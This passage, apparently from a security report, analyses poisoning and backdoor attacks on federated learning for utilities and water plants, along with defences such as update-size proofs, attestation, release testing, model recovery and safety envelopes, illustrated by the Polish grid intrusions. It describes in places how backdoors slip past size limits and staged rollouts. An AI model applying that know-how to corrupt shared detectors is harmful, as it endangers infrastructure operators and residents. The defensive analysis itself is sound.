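As a defence, Hossain and colleagues propose choosing $\varepsilon$ before training starts. A program tries different values and learns which earn the highest reward. The reward is higher when $\varepsilon$ is small and when the model's error is low both with and without an attack. The designer sets the weight of each factor and has to simulate the attack beforehand to measure the errors.

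The 2022 results mainly show that the program settles on a stable choice. The follow-up compares this defence with Krum when about 7% of participants are malicious. Krum narrowed the gap between the errors with and without an attack, but it raised both errors by rejecting useful updates that looked odd only because of their noise. Without Krum, the program found two good values of $\varepsilon$, about 0.98 for more privacy and about 1.31 for the lowest error.

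Reducing the noise makes a malicious update harder to hide but also weakens participants' privacy, so the defence is a compromise. Keeping the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ secret would not be a dependable safeguard. Hossain and colleagues assume that the attacker knows it, since organisations such as Apple, Google and the US Census Bureau publish theirs to win trust.

Another option is for the coordinator to add the noise after combining the updates. It can then inspect the updates before combining them, and the noise still limits what other participants can learn from the shared model. But participants have to trust the coordinator with their noise-free updates.

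### Proving that a hidden update is small

Cryptography can restore one of the lost defences, a limit on the size of each update. In RoFL, each participant publishes commitments to the entries of its masked update and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, the kind the water plants used for their telemetry. The proof shows that the update's length, or its largest entry, is below a limit. The coordinator can check the proof without seeing the update, and can also check that the masks cancel. The −19 in the running example would fail a limit of 1.5.

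The same kind of proof could fix a weakness in the sign-voting defence for household forecasts, where a participant could encrypt −1,000 in place of −1. Requiring proof that every entry has a magnitude of at most 1 would prevent this.

*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) makes such proofs much smaller. RoFL needs a separate commitment for every entry, while ACORN uses a single short one for the whole update. The first of ACORN's two versions detects cheating but then has to abandon the round, so one malicious utility could stop training altogether. The second identifies cheats and continues without them. In that version, the two participants who share a mask both commit to it, and the coordinator looks for mismatches.

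*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of messages that participants and the coordinator exchange. Participants encrypt their updates, and the coordinator adds them up without decrypting them. A second, much smaller aggregation adds up the keys and unlocks only the total. Malicious participants can then affect the result only by submitting a false update within the permitted size.

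The figures in the table are for one round. The data volumes are for 1,000 participants and an update with about 262,000 entries, which would take about 0.7 megabytes without protection.

| System | Cost to each participant | Message exchanges | If a participant cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Over 51 MB of data | 6 | Round fails |
| ACORN, detection only | 1.03 MB of data | 7 | Round fails |
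| ACORN, with exclusion | 1.35 MB of data | 9 to 13 | Round continues |
| Armadillo | About 1.6 times the computation of ACORN with exclusion | 3 | Round continues |

The entry for RoFL's response to cheating follows the account by Ma and colleagues. The RoFL paper itself, by Lycklama and colleagues, describes a coordinator that discards an update with an invalid proof and flags the sender.

Computation should not be an obstacle for a utility. Bell and colleagues report that with the detection-only version, a standard laptop needs less than 80 seconds for an update with 250,000 entries. If the time grows in proportion to the number of entries, the digit-recognition network with 1.66 million parameters would take about nine minutes. That is acceptable for a plant that trains once a day, but perhaps not for a small gateway.

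The assumptions behind these systems suit large fleets better. Ma and colleagues chose settings for at most 5% malicious participants, but in a group of ten utilities, a single malicious one makes up 10%. Armadillo and the version of ACORN that excludes cheating participants also assume that the coordinator follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn about the data. Bell and colleagues warn that a dishonest coordinator could send altered models to chosen participants to extract their data. Participants can guard against this by comparing digital fingerprints of the models they receive.

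Some other systems split each update between several servers, so that no single server can read it. For example, a value of 3 might become 10 on one server and −7 on another. These systems can check inputs more efficiently. But Su, Bangalore and colleagues point out in *SCIF* that when a server is malicious, many of them still protect privacy but no longer guarantee that the inputs are valid. Ma and colleagues think independent servers are rarely realistic when one company runs the training. Utilities might find them easier to arrange. For instance, a regulator could run one server and a university the other.

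### What an attacker can do within the limit

Like the norm-based rule for disturbance classifiers, a limit on an update's size does not restrict its direction. An attacker in the running example can send −1.5 with a valid proof. The updates that the water-plant attackers trained on poisoned data would probably have passed the check too.

Lycklama and colleagues tested a limit on the length of updates against targeted attacks on digit and photograph classifiers. Without a limit, a single malicious participant could plant a backdoor in one round by enlarging its update. The limit prevented this. It also stopped a participant that attacked in every round, as long as the target was common in honest data, such as an ordinary handwritten 7 that the attacker wanted the model to read as a 1. They set the limit at 1.5 times the median update length in each round, because honest updates shrink as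 training proceeds and a fixed limit would become too loose.

For rare targets, however, one malicious participant in each round was enough to teach the digit classifier to misread sevens written in the European style, with a bar through the stem. The attack succeeded half the time after 75 rounds. Teaching the photograph classifier to mistake one airline's planes for trucks took 500 rounds to reach the same rate. Honest participants had few or no such images, so their updates did little to correct the error. A model learns rare false cases in the same way as rare honest ones, and the researchers doubt that any defence could block the false cases without also making the model worse at learning the honest ones.

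Lycklama and colleagues consider this attack a minor threat in practice because a device in a large fleet seldom takes part in round after round. But in a federation of ten utilities, all ten take part in every round, and a malicious one has a tenth of the weight, compared with a thirtieth or a fortieth in these experiments. Honest plants also have few recordings of attacks, so the inputs an attacker would target in an intrusion detector are rare. A small federation should therefore expect the attack that a size limit fails to stop.

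A coordinator would need proofs about each update's direction to detect malicious updates more reliably. The similarity proofs in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* partly meet this need, but an update that resembles honest ones can still carry a backdoor.

### Inspection inside protected hardware

A coordinator can also apply a robust rule to updates that nobody can read. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory is normally unreadable to the rest of the computer and its administrator. Participants encrypt their updates so that only a program in this area can decrypt them. The program runs Krum, FLTrust or a test on clean data and releases only the new model.

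Before sending anything, participants check a signed statement from the coordinator's hardware that identifies the program it is running. This confirms that the coordinator is using the agreed rule, but it doesn't verify the updates. Attesting the participants' own devices requires a separate check. The program needs much less computation than cryptographic proofs because it works on unencrypted numbers.

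This approach requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and design. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware, for example by measuring how long operations take or which parts of memory they use. Any attack that gets past the chosen rule still works. With ten different plants, the program would be no better than an open coordinator at telling unusual but honest updates from malicious ones, and an engineer could examine a doubtful update only if the participants had agreed in advance that the program may release it.

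### When a few utilities might show their updates

Secure aggregation hides each participant's update among the others, which works less well with only ten utilities. According to Bell and colleagues, practical systems require at least 100 to 10,000 participants in each sum, depending on the use. In a federation of ten, each utility can subtract its own update from the total and learn the combined update of the other nine. If nine of them pooled their updates, they could calculate the tenth exactly. Masking therefore gives a small federation less privacy than it gives a large fleet. It also prevents the inspection of individual updates, which a small federation needs more because each member has more influence on the shared model.

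A few known utilities might reasonably let a coordinator see individual updates if they trust it to keep them confidential and if a corrupted model would do more harm than a leaked update. A shared intrusion detector seems a good candidate for this arrangement. The coordinator could be a sector body with no commercial interest in the data, bound by contract to delete the updates after a fixed period. Until then, it would have to protect them well, since an intruder who copied them might learn how the members' plants operate. Before agreeing, members should test how much of their telemetry an expert can reconstruct from a real update.

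Each utility could publish a commitment to its update, keep the update sealed, and open it for an auditor if the shared detector later missed an attack. The commitment would prevent the utility from substituting a harmless version. This would not stop the first attack, but it could identify the participant responsible if the poisoning left a recognisable trace.

For household meters, secure aggregation with proofs of update size is the better choice, because the updates concern residents' private lives, residents cannot easily negotiate terms with the coordinator, and one meter among thousands has little influence on the shared model. If a utility will not show its updates even to a coordinator it helped choose, its partners have to decide whether to accept updates they cannot inspect, and it may be safer for each utility to train its own model.

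## How likely poisoning is in real deployments

Operators that stay out of a federation to avoid poisoning lose the benefits of a shared model, so it matters how likely poisoning is. In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker controlled at least a tenth of the participants, and some researchers argue that no real attacker could reach that share. Their argument is strong for fleets of phones, but in a federation of ten plants, an attacker would only need to break into one. Recent intrusions into energy and water systems suggest that determined attackers can do this.

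### The sceptical case

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) examined untargeted attacks under the conditions of federations that companies run. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which uses federated learning to train its Gboard phone keyboard. Earlier studies typically simulated 50 to 100 participants, all taking part in every round, with 20% to 50% of them malicious. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control about 250 million phones to make a quarter of its participants malicious.

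The researchers consider much smaller shares realistic, at most 0.1% for an attacker who can only falsify data and 0.01% for one who alters updates, which requires breaking into the device. Such an attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and disable their protections, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or exploit a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade security software and might need skilled engineers to keep up with changes in the training program. The attacker could use the same access to steal passwords or install ransomware.

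They tested these shares in simulated federations of 1,000 to 34,000 participants, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round. The table gives the shared model's accuracy with plain averaging.

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Update poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Customer purchases | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

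Robust rules reduced the damage to one percentage point or less at these shares. In a separate test of 5,000 rounds, 0.1% of participants altered their updates. MultiKrum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and norm clipping lost less than 5 points.

Shejwalkar and colleagues favour norm clipping because it requires little computation. MultiKrum compares every pair of updates, which means about 12.5 million comparisons in a round with 5,000 phones. With ten utilities it would make only 45, so a small federation has no computational reason to avoid it.

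They also recommend limiting how many records each participant may use. In tests on handwriting and photographs, data poisoning by up to 1% of participants had a negligible effect even when each attacker used 1,000 times as many records as an average honest participant. The training software on each device could enforce this limit, since an attacker who can only falsify data does not control that software.

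### Weaknesses in the phone results

The researchers call plain averaging "highly robust", but in their table, update poisoning by one participant in 10,000 (0.01%) lowered accuracy by 10 points on handwriting and 9 on purchases. A later passage gives the loss on handwriting as about 2 points from update poisoning and 5 from data poisoning, and the paper doesn't explain the conflict with the table. The figure for photographs is also hard to interpret, because that test normally used 1,000 participants, and 0.01% of 1,000 is a tenth of a participant.

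The way they measured accuracy also overstates how well plain averaging performs. They recorded the model's highest accuracy in any round, although they note that one enormous malicious update stops a plain average from learning anything further. If 3 of 34,000 participants are malicious and 50 take part in each round, the chance of drawing none of the three is 99.6% in a single round, but only about 1% over 1,000 rounds. A coordinator that tests every version and keeps the best would benefit from the good early rounds, but one that releases the last version without testing could release a useless model.

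The study did not test targeted attacks or backdoors. According to its appendix, simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, even though the same technique hardly affects overall accuracy in an unprotected federation. Finding that untargeted attacks do little harm is therefore weak evidence that an intrusion detector is safe from an attacker who wants it to miss one kind of attack.

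### Why the argument is weaker for ten plants

For federations of organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only data poisoning. In their scenario, each organisation, such as a bank, holds data from many customers, a small share of whom submit false records. They found that the false records had no effect even with plain averaging, whether the malicious customers were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations.

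An intruder can corrupt all of a plant's telemetry more easily than malicious customers can corrupt all of a bank's records. If 1% of the customers across 50 equally large banks are malicious and all use the same bank, they make up half of that bank's customers but still supply only 1% of the federation's records. In a federation of plants, an intruder who falsifies the telemetry of one plant in ten can corrupt 10% of the records.

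The researchers did not test update poisoning among organisations because they considered it impractical. The participants are bound by contract and use professionally maintained software, and an attacker would have to stay inside one of them for a long time. The researchers describe large data breaches, by contrast, as short-lived and limited to stealing information.

That reasoning fits a large bank better than a municipal utility where one person handles all the IT. A contract may deter a member from cheating its partners, but it does not deter a foreign intelligence service that has broken into the member's network. The intrusions in Poland also show that attackers can do more than steal information.

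### Backdoors that worked less reliably

Chen and colleagues made a similar argument about backdoors in March 2026, and tested it on six data sets of images, text and tables. Their federation had 100 participants, between 1% and 10% of them malicious, and the coordinator chose 10 at random in each round. They used plain averaging with no defences, and did not let attackers enlarge their updates.

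They compared a setting where participants had similar data, computers and connections with one where all three varied. They measured each attack's average success over the last tenth of training, because a backdoor that works in the final round may have failed in the round before.

Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the data sets when participants were uniform, but results depended heavily on the attack and the data when participants varied. On hospital records, an attack called EdgeCase worked at every tested proportion of malicious participants, while three others did much worse. On purchase records, an attack that divides its pattern among several participants succeeded at one proportion, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed there too, so an operator would have noticed. Adding malicious participants did not always make an attack stronger.

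Several attacks still had high success rates on photographs, film reviews and news articles. EdgeCase is the most worrying for infrastructure because it targets inputs that rarely occur in honest data, as did the attacks that a limit on update size failed to stop.

The paper, a preprint, shows its success rates only in graphs, so it gives no exact figure for how much weaker the attacks became. It also leaves out its incomplete results for untargeted attacks. The two settings, as the paper defines them, differ only in how uniform the participants are, so comparing them does not show how much of the drop, if any, came from choosing participants at random.

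### How often an attacker gets a turn

Chen and colleagues use two calculations to show that earlier studies assumed too much. To have at least four malicious participants among the ten in a round, with 99% probability, an attacker would need to control at least 71 of the 100. And if a tenth of participants take part in each round, they put the chance of attacking in five rounds in a row at

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

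This is correct for one named participant and five given rounds. An attacker who controls several participants needs only one of them to take part each time. If $m$ of $N$ participants are malicious and the coordinator draws $n$ at random, the chance of drawing at least one is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-m}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

If 10 of 100 participants are malicious and 10 are drawn per round, the probability $P$ of drawing at least one malicious participant in a round is about 0.67. The probability of this happening five rounds in a row is $0.67^5$, or about 0.13, which is about 13,000 times the published figure.

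| Federation | Malicious participants | Chance of at least one in a given round | Chance in five given rounds in a row | Expected number in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 participants, 10 drawn | 1 | 0.10 | 0.00001 | 50 |
| 100 participants, 10 drawn | 5 | 0.42 | 0.012 | 208 |
| 100 participants, 10 drawn | 10 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 335 |
| 10 plants, all take part | 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 |

The last column shows how often a round includes at least one malicious participant. In every row, each participant in a round supplies about a tenth of the update if the data sets are of similar size. One malicious participant among 100 therefore has about 1% of the influence over a whole training run, while one compromised plant among ten has about 10% of the influence over every round.

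An attack may not need five rounds in a row or four attackers at once. The backdoor that changed a vehicle's predicted path used an average of one malicious vehicle among the ten in each round. The figure of 71 is a good objection to studies that assumed four attackers in every round, but it doesn't show that an attacker who controls fewer participants would fail.

In the earlier example of 10,000 meters with 1,000 in each round, 0.1% is ten meters, and at least one of them would take part in about 65% of rounds. Random selection would not keep the attacker out, but norm clipping would prevent a malicious meter from using a very large update to make up for its small weight.

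### How an intruder could become a participant

The most direct way to poison a shared model is to hijack devices already in the federation. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large combined heat and power plant in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national cyber incident team, describes how they did it. At every farm, the remote-access gateway was reachable from the internet and did not require a second login factor. Many of the devices behind it still had their default passwords.

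The attackers damaged controllers and cut the farms' communication with the grid operators, but the farms kept generating electricity. Where an operator's workstation had a different password, the attackers failed to guess it and the machine survived. CERT Polska says reusing accounts and passwords across sites is common in the industry. The difficulty of buying or breaking into phones one at a time is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of hijacking industrial devices. If 30 farms trained a shared model on devices with the same password, an attacker who learned it might control every participant.

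Attackers can also control large numbers of hijacked devices for years. The US Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026) that it had taken over internet domains behind two platforms that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used to hide the origin of their attacks on critical infrastructure. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reports that the campaign relied on compromised internet-connected devices. The devices were in more than 130 countries, according to the FBI statement in MeriTalk's *FBI, DOJ Seize China-Linked Hacking Platforms Targeting Federal Agencies*.

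The hijacked devices relayed traffic and did not train models. If a device did train a model, malware that reached the training software could falsify the device's data or updates. But devices spread over 130 countries belong to many owners, so a large botnet may contain few members of any one federation.

An attacker can instead take over an operator. The large Polish heat and power plant supplies nearly half a million customers. Intruders were in its network between March and July 2025 and copied the database that holds its users' login credentials. There were intruders in the network again late in the year, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that they were the same group. A plant that trained once a day would have completed about 270 rounds between the end of March and the attack on 29 December. The intruders may not have had access throughout, but they clearly had time to do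 more than steal data.

Small utilities are also targets. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports a July 2026 attack on the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement. It also says US agencies have warned of malware targeting industrial controllers in the energy, water and agricultural sectors. The attackers used AI to write some of their tools, which the agencies say greatly reduces the expertise and time needed. This weakens the 2021 argument that attackers would need an expensive engineering team, although taking over a controller differs from designing a poisoned update.

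A supplier's software update could compromise many participants at once. The attackers in the Polish case showed what a corrupted update can do, though they did not need to break into a supplier. They logged in to controllers and uploaded damaged firmware, the basic software that runs a device, which made the controllers restart endlessly. Some controllers could check an update's digital signature, but none of these had the feature switched on, and a known flaw would have let the attackers bypass it.

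Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an insider who could corrupt many participants through the software they share could probably control the coordinator too. No aggregation rule would help then, because the attacker could send out any model.

An attacker might also invent participants. Adding 100 false meters to a fleet of 1,000 genuine ones would give the attacker about 9% of the meters. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that companies already prevent this, but industrial networks often identify devices poorly. ITPro's *CISA shares lessons learned from Polish power grid hack* reports the US agency's warning that many still use old protocols without basic authentication, so an intruder can impersonate a device. Ten utilities that know one another would notice an extra member, and attestation can make it harder to add false devices to a fleet.

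A private network does not guarantee that its devices are trustworthy. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how an intruder attacked a smaller heat and power plant, reaching its control network through a private mobile network. A configuration error allowed any device on the mobile network to contact any other. Surveys of organisations with similar systems found that this set-up was common in Poland. If a federated learning coordinator accepted updates from any device on such a network, an intruder with the same access could send it corrupted ones.

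### Which federations are in operation

Shejwalkar and colleagues name three federations that were operating in 2021: Gboard's word predictions, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, and credit-risk predictions at the Chinese bank WeBank. None of them runs physical equipment. NVIDIA's federation of data centres has produced driving models, but most automotive projects that train models in the vehicles themselves are pilots. The studies of water plants, electricity grids and gateways used recorded data, simulations or small test boards, so they are not evidence that such federations are in use.

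These examples come from research papers and company or project pages. The search for them did not cover utilities' announcements, industrial suppliers' case studies or incident databases, so it is unclear how many utilities or factories routinely use federated learning, or whether any poisoning of their shared models has been publicly recorded. The intrusions in Poland and the United States are evidence that attackers can get in, but not that they have poisoned a shared model.

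Even a thorough search that found no poisoning would be weak evidence of safety. A successful targeted attack may leave overall accuracy unchanged. Untargeted attacks can also be hard to recognise. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85% without the attack. When a shared detector misses an attack, an operator may assume the detector is weak and never examine how other participants trained it.

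A new federation might start with little protection, judging by the available software. Chen and colleagues class eight platforms as suitable for real deployments and not just simulation, and six of them list no protection against poisoning. A utility that installed one of these six would have to add a robust rule itself.

### Simpler attacks for the same intruder

An intruder who wants to stop a plant has little reason to poison a model. At the smaller Polish heat and power plant, which supplies 50,000 residents, the attack shut down a steam turbine and the process water treatment system. The operators responded quickly, so the outage was short and residents kept their heating. Still, the attack affected equipment directly, whereas a poisoned detector has no effect until someone carries out a further attack.

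| Attacker's aim | Simpler attack | What poisoning could add |
|---|---|---|
| Stop equipment now | Shut it down or damage its controllers | Almost nothing |
| Extort money | Ransomware | Almost nothing |
| Hide inside one plant | Switch off its detector or falsify the readings | The detector still appears to work |
| Hide inside several plants | Tamper with each detector separately | One intrusion weakens all the detectors |

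Poisoning therefore makes most sense for a patient attacker who wants to enter several plants later without raising an alarm. It is more useful when the other plants are well defended, because the attacker can corrupt their shared detector through the weakest member. If all the plants have the same default password, the attacker can enter each one directly, as happened at the Polish farms.

The attack on the large heat and power plant shows why an attacker might want to corrupt a detector. When the intruders tried to destroy the plant's data, its security software detected and blocked the attempt. CERT Polska does not link this software to federated learning. But if a shared model had been used to detect the attack, corrupting that model beforehand could have let the attack succeed.

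Federated learning can also open a route between networks that operators have tried to keep apart. Polish grid operators typically require wind and solar farms to communicate with them over simple serial links, which makes it harder for an intruder at a farm to attack the operator's network. If the farms and the operator trained a shared model, a corrupted update could influence software on the operator's side without the intruder logging in there.

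Nobody has measured how often an intruder would choose poisoning, but a hypothetical example shows how the risks combine. Suppose each of ten utilities has an independent 2% chance per year that an intruder reaches its training computer. The chance that this happens to at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

If one intruder in twenty tried to poison the model, the chance of an attempt would be about 1% a year. Expanding the federation to 30 utilities would raise the chance of at least one intrusion to about 45%, but would reduce a single compromised member's influence on each round from a tenth to a thirtieth. If members shared a supplier or password, this calculation would underestimate the damage, because one intrusion could compromise many of them at once.

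## Keeping a corrupted model from causing physical harm

No aggregation rule stops every malicious update, so an operator needs a way to limit the damage when one gets through. Attestation checks the software that produced each update, and release tests check the finished model. Staged release limits how many sites run the model at first. A safety envelope limits what the model can do to equipment.

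### Which software produced the update

Attestation gives a remote coordinator evidence that a device is running the expected software. The device's trusted execution environment, the protected area of its processor, measures the software and signs the result. The coordinator verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one.

An intruder could still hijack the right program while it runs. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents Sentinel, a prototype built on Raspberry Pi computers that records the training itself. In each round, the coordinator sends the participant the shared model and a fresh random number. A recorder in the protected hardware logs the order of the program's steps and how it uses its data, settings, parameters and gradients. The data and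 settings must stay the same, and only the training steps may change the parameters. The hardware signs the log together with the update and the random number, so the participant cannot reuse an old report. The coordinator discards any update whose log shows a deviation.

With hardware attestation, the coordinator does not compare updates with one another, so an honest plant with unusual equipment passes as easily as a typical one, and the heterogeneity limit on aggregation rules does not apply. Attestation could also tie an update to the telemetry that passed the water plants' physics check. It would need far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof of training, but the federation would have to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

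Sentinel protects the data once the program has loaded them, but does not establish where they came from. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) extends the protection back to the sensor. In its system, SLAPP, one protected function reads the sensor and stores the reading, and another trains on the stored readings. The device proves that it trained only on readings collected by the first function, without revealing the readings. SLAPP runs on the cheap microcontrollers found in many small devices, so it would suit a meter with a built-in sensor. In a water plant, the training computer receives readings over a network from several controllers, and each controller would need the same protection.

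Neither system is claimed to stop physical attacks. Attestation has the same limit as signed sensor readings. If someone warms a temperature sensor with a hairdryer, the false reading still passes. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, makes the same point about mobile networks, where an attacker can create a condition that a device then reports accurately. The table shows how these limits apply to attacks from the earlier experiments.

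| Attack | Would attestation stop it? |
|---|---|
| A vehicle sends a model altered to predict badly | Yes |
| A water plant adds recorded attacks to its training data | Only if the protection extends to the sensors |
| An intruder alters readings on the plant's network | Only if the sensors or controllers sign them |
| Infected cameras send malware traffic through an honest gateway | No |

### What 299 successful tests show

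Before releasing a new model, the coordinator can run it and the current model on held-out data (records that neither model trained on). It should compare the results case by case. Suppose both models catch 90 of 100 recorded attacks, but the new one misses eight that the current one caught and catches eight that the current one missed. If all eight new misses involve the same pump, an engineer should find out why before the release. The current model may already contain the same fault if the poisoning began earlier, so it helps to include an older release in the comparison.

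Ordinary held-out data reveal little about a backdoor. In *FedUP*, Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) planted one in a photograph classifier in ten settings. The poisoned models gave the attacker's chosen label to between 73% and 93% of images that contained a small white square. Their accuracy on ordinary images was 73% to 76%, compared with 71% to 75% after the researchers removed the backdoor. In eight of the ten settings, the poisoned model was slightly more accurate on ordinary images than the cleaned one, so a coordinator that chose between them by this measure would have released the poisoned model.

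The coordinator therefore also needs tests of named dangerous scenarios, such as a tank about to overflow or a severe cold spell, with the required response written down beforehand. The number of trials depends on how rare a failure has to be. If a model fails in a share $p$ of trials, the probability of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 1%, this drops below 5% when

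$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

If 299 trials produce no failures, that supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, 299 trials would all succeed less than one time in twenty. A single failure raises the requirement to 473 trials, and stricter claims require many more.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failure |
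|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

These numbers apply to each scenario separately, so testing ten scenarios at the 1% level would take 2,990 trials. The trials must also be independent, which is hard to achieve with recorded attacks. The thousands of attack readings in the SWaT record come from only 36 attacks. If a detector caught all 36 and each counted as one trial, the result would support only the claim that its miss rate is below about 8%, and only for attacks similar to those the researchers chose to stage.

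A backdoor defeats this reasoning. Suppose the trigger occurs naturally in one reading in a million. The chance that 299 random trials include it is about 0.03%, so the model will almost certainly pass, and the claim that it fails in less than 1% of ordinary conditions will be true. But an attacker who can produce the trigger decides when it appears, and the model may then fail every time. More random trials would hardly help, because the testers don't know what the trigger looks like.

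Tests on named scenarios are more likely to catch an attack when it targets a situation that engineers would think to test. The poisoned power-quality classifier in the earlier experiment would have failed a test on third harmonics, but the vehicle model that turned when a coloured square appeared would have passed tests on any list of dangerous traffic situations that left out the square. The coordinator should keep some scenarios secret from the participants, since a malicious participant could otherwise avoid them. Each site should also test the model on its own recordings, which the coordinator does not have.

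### Releasing the model to a few sites first

A federation can install a new model at one site, then at several, and then at all. At first the new model can run alongside the old one without controlling anything, while engineers compare the outputs.

Releasing a model in stages works best in a large fleet, for faults that appear in normal use. Suppose a fault shows up on average once in 100 gateway-weeks. Running the model on ten gateways for a week has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and running it on 100 gateways the next week has about a 63% chance. A fleet of 1,000 would have about a 67% chance of finding the fault before the other 900 gateways received the model. A single water plant testing the model for its nine partners would need nearly two years to reach a 63% chance.

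A staged rollout would still miss a backdoor if the attacker waited to trigger it until every site had the new model. A federation of ten plants could keep two on the previous release, so that an attack the new detector misses might still raise an alarm at those two, provided the previous release was sound.

If engineers find a fault, every site should be able to reinstall an earlier version quickly, even if it cannot reach the coordinator. Choosing a version to trust is harder. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that the coordinator does not know in which round the attack began, so it may be unable to identify a clean model. If the large Polish heat and power plant had been training a shared detector while intruders were in its network, its partners might have had to return to a model from before March 2025 and lose everything the detector had learned since.

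### Removing a participant's past influence

The surest way to remove a malicious participant's influence is to exclude that participant and retrain the model from scratch. The honest participants then have to repeat all their work, and the sites need a substitute for the shared model in the meantime. Cao and colleagues designed FedRecover to avoid most of this repeated work.

FedRecover requires the coordinator to keep every shared model and every participant's update from every round. After someone identifies the malicious participants, the coordinator restarts from the original untrained model and repeats the training without them. It cannot just add up the honest participants' old updates, because they computed those for a model that the attacker had already influenced. When Cao and colleagues tried this, the resulting model did little better than guessing. FedRecover instead corrects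 each old update:

$$\hat{g} = \bar{g} + H\,(\hat{w} - \bar{w})$$

Here $\bar{g}$ is the stored update, $\bar{w}$ the shared model the participant received at the time, and $\hat{w}$ the recovered model in the same round. $H$ describes how the update changes with the parameters. For a model with one parameter, suppose the stored update was 0.6 at a parameter value of 2.0, the recovered model's parameter is 1.5, and $H$ is 0.4. The corrected update is $0.6 + 0.4 \times (-0.5) = 0.4$.

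The coordinator estimates $H$ from rounds in which the honest participants actually train. In the main experiments, these were the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. A participant also recomputes any update whose estimate looks abnormally large.

In one test with handwritten digits and trimmed-mean aggregation, 40 of the 100 participants planted a backdoor. The backdoor worked every time in the poisoned model and 1% of the time in the recovered one. The recovered model misread 7% of ordinary digits, the same as a model retrained from scratch, but recovery took 88% less work from the honest participants than retraining. Recovery from an untargeted attack also succeeded when the list of malicious participants contained mistakes, except under plain averaging when the list missed 40% or more of the malicious participants.

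Romandini and colleagues' method, FedUP, needs only the models that participants sent in the last round. The coordinator averages the honest participants' models and the malicious participants' models separately. It ranks the parameters by how much the two averages differ, giving more weight to parameters with large values in the shared model. It then sets the top few per cent to zero in the honest average, and the honest participants train the result for a few more rounds.

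In the ten backdoor settings, this reduced the attack's success rate from 73–93% to 2–5%. It took one to three extra rounds, compared with 23 to 56 for retraining from scratch. Excluding the malicious participants and continuing ordinary training did not fully remove the backdoor within ten rounds. When the researchers also wrongly removed an honest participant, ordinary accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

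The malicious participants in these tests were still attacking in the last round. If an intruder at a utility had planted a backdoor in spring and behaved honestly since, the utility's latest model would look much like the others, and FedUP would find little difference between them. FedRecover handles this case better because it rebuilds the model from the start. Romandini and colleagues also report results for the best share of parameters to remove in each setting. An operator who did not know the trigger could not measure which share worked best, although they found that somewhat higher or lower shares made little difference.

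Storage is a minor obstacle for a small federation. FedRecover needed at most 200 gigabytes in the experiments. Ten utilities that trained a model with 1.66 million parameters for 2,000 rounds would produce about 150 gigabytes of records, which would fit on one disk. Confidentiality is a greater problem. Both methods require individual updates or models, which secure aggregation hides. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who broke into the coordinator after training could exploit the stored updates. A federation that deletes old updates to protect its members' telemetry cannot use FedRecover later.

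Both methods also require someone to identify the malicious participant first. In an infrastructure federation, the first sign of corruption may be an attack that the shared detector missed, and investigators would then have to work out which of ten plants had corrupted it. The experiments used images, purchase records and phone sensor data, so nobody has shown that either method can repair a detector for a physical plant.

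### A simpler controller behind the learned one

A safety envelope is the set of physical limits that an independent mechanism enforces regardless of a learned model's output. Engineers usually build one with the Simplex design. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a high-performance controller that engineers may be unable to verify fully, a backup controller that they have verified, and a monitor that switches to the backup when the system is about to violate the limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, not do everything the main controller does.

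In a water supply system, for example, a learned controller might schedule the pumps for hours when electricity is clean or cheap, while the backup only shuts an inlet valve. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) studies such learned scheduling and uses a traditional controller, designed to keep tanks at a safe level, as its safety benchmark.

Suppose a tank has a cross-section of 2 square metres and a net inflow of 4 cubic metres an hour. Its level rises by 4/2 = 2 metres an hour. If the backup takes over when the water is 0.2 metres below the overflow point, it has

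$$\frac{0.2\ \text{m}}{2\ \text{m/h}} = 0.1\ \text{h} = 6\ \text{minutes}$$

to stop the inflow. The sensor has to register the level, the monitor has to switch, and the valve has to close within that time. If all this takes three minutes, the limit leaves a margin of three more.

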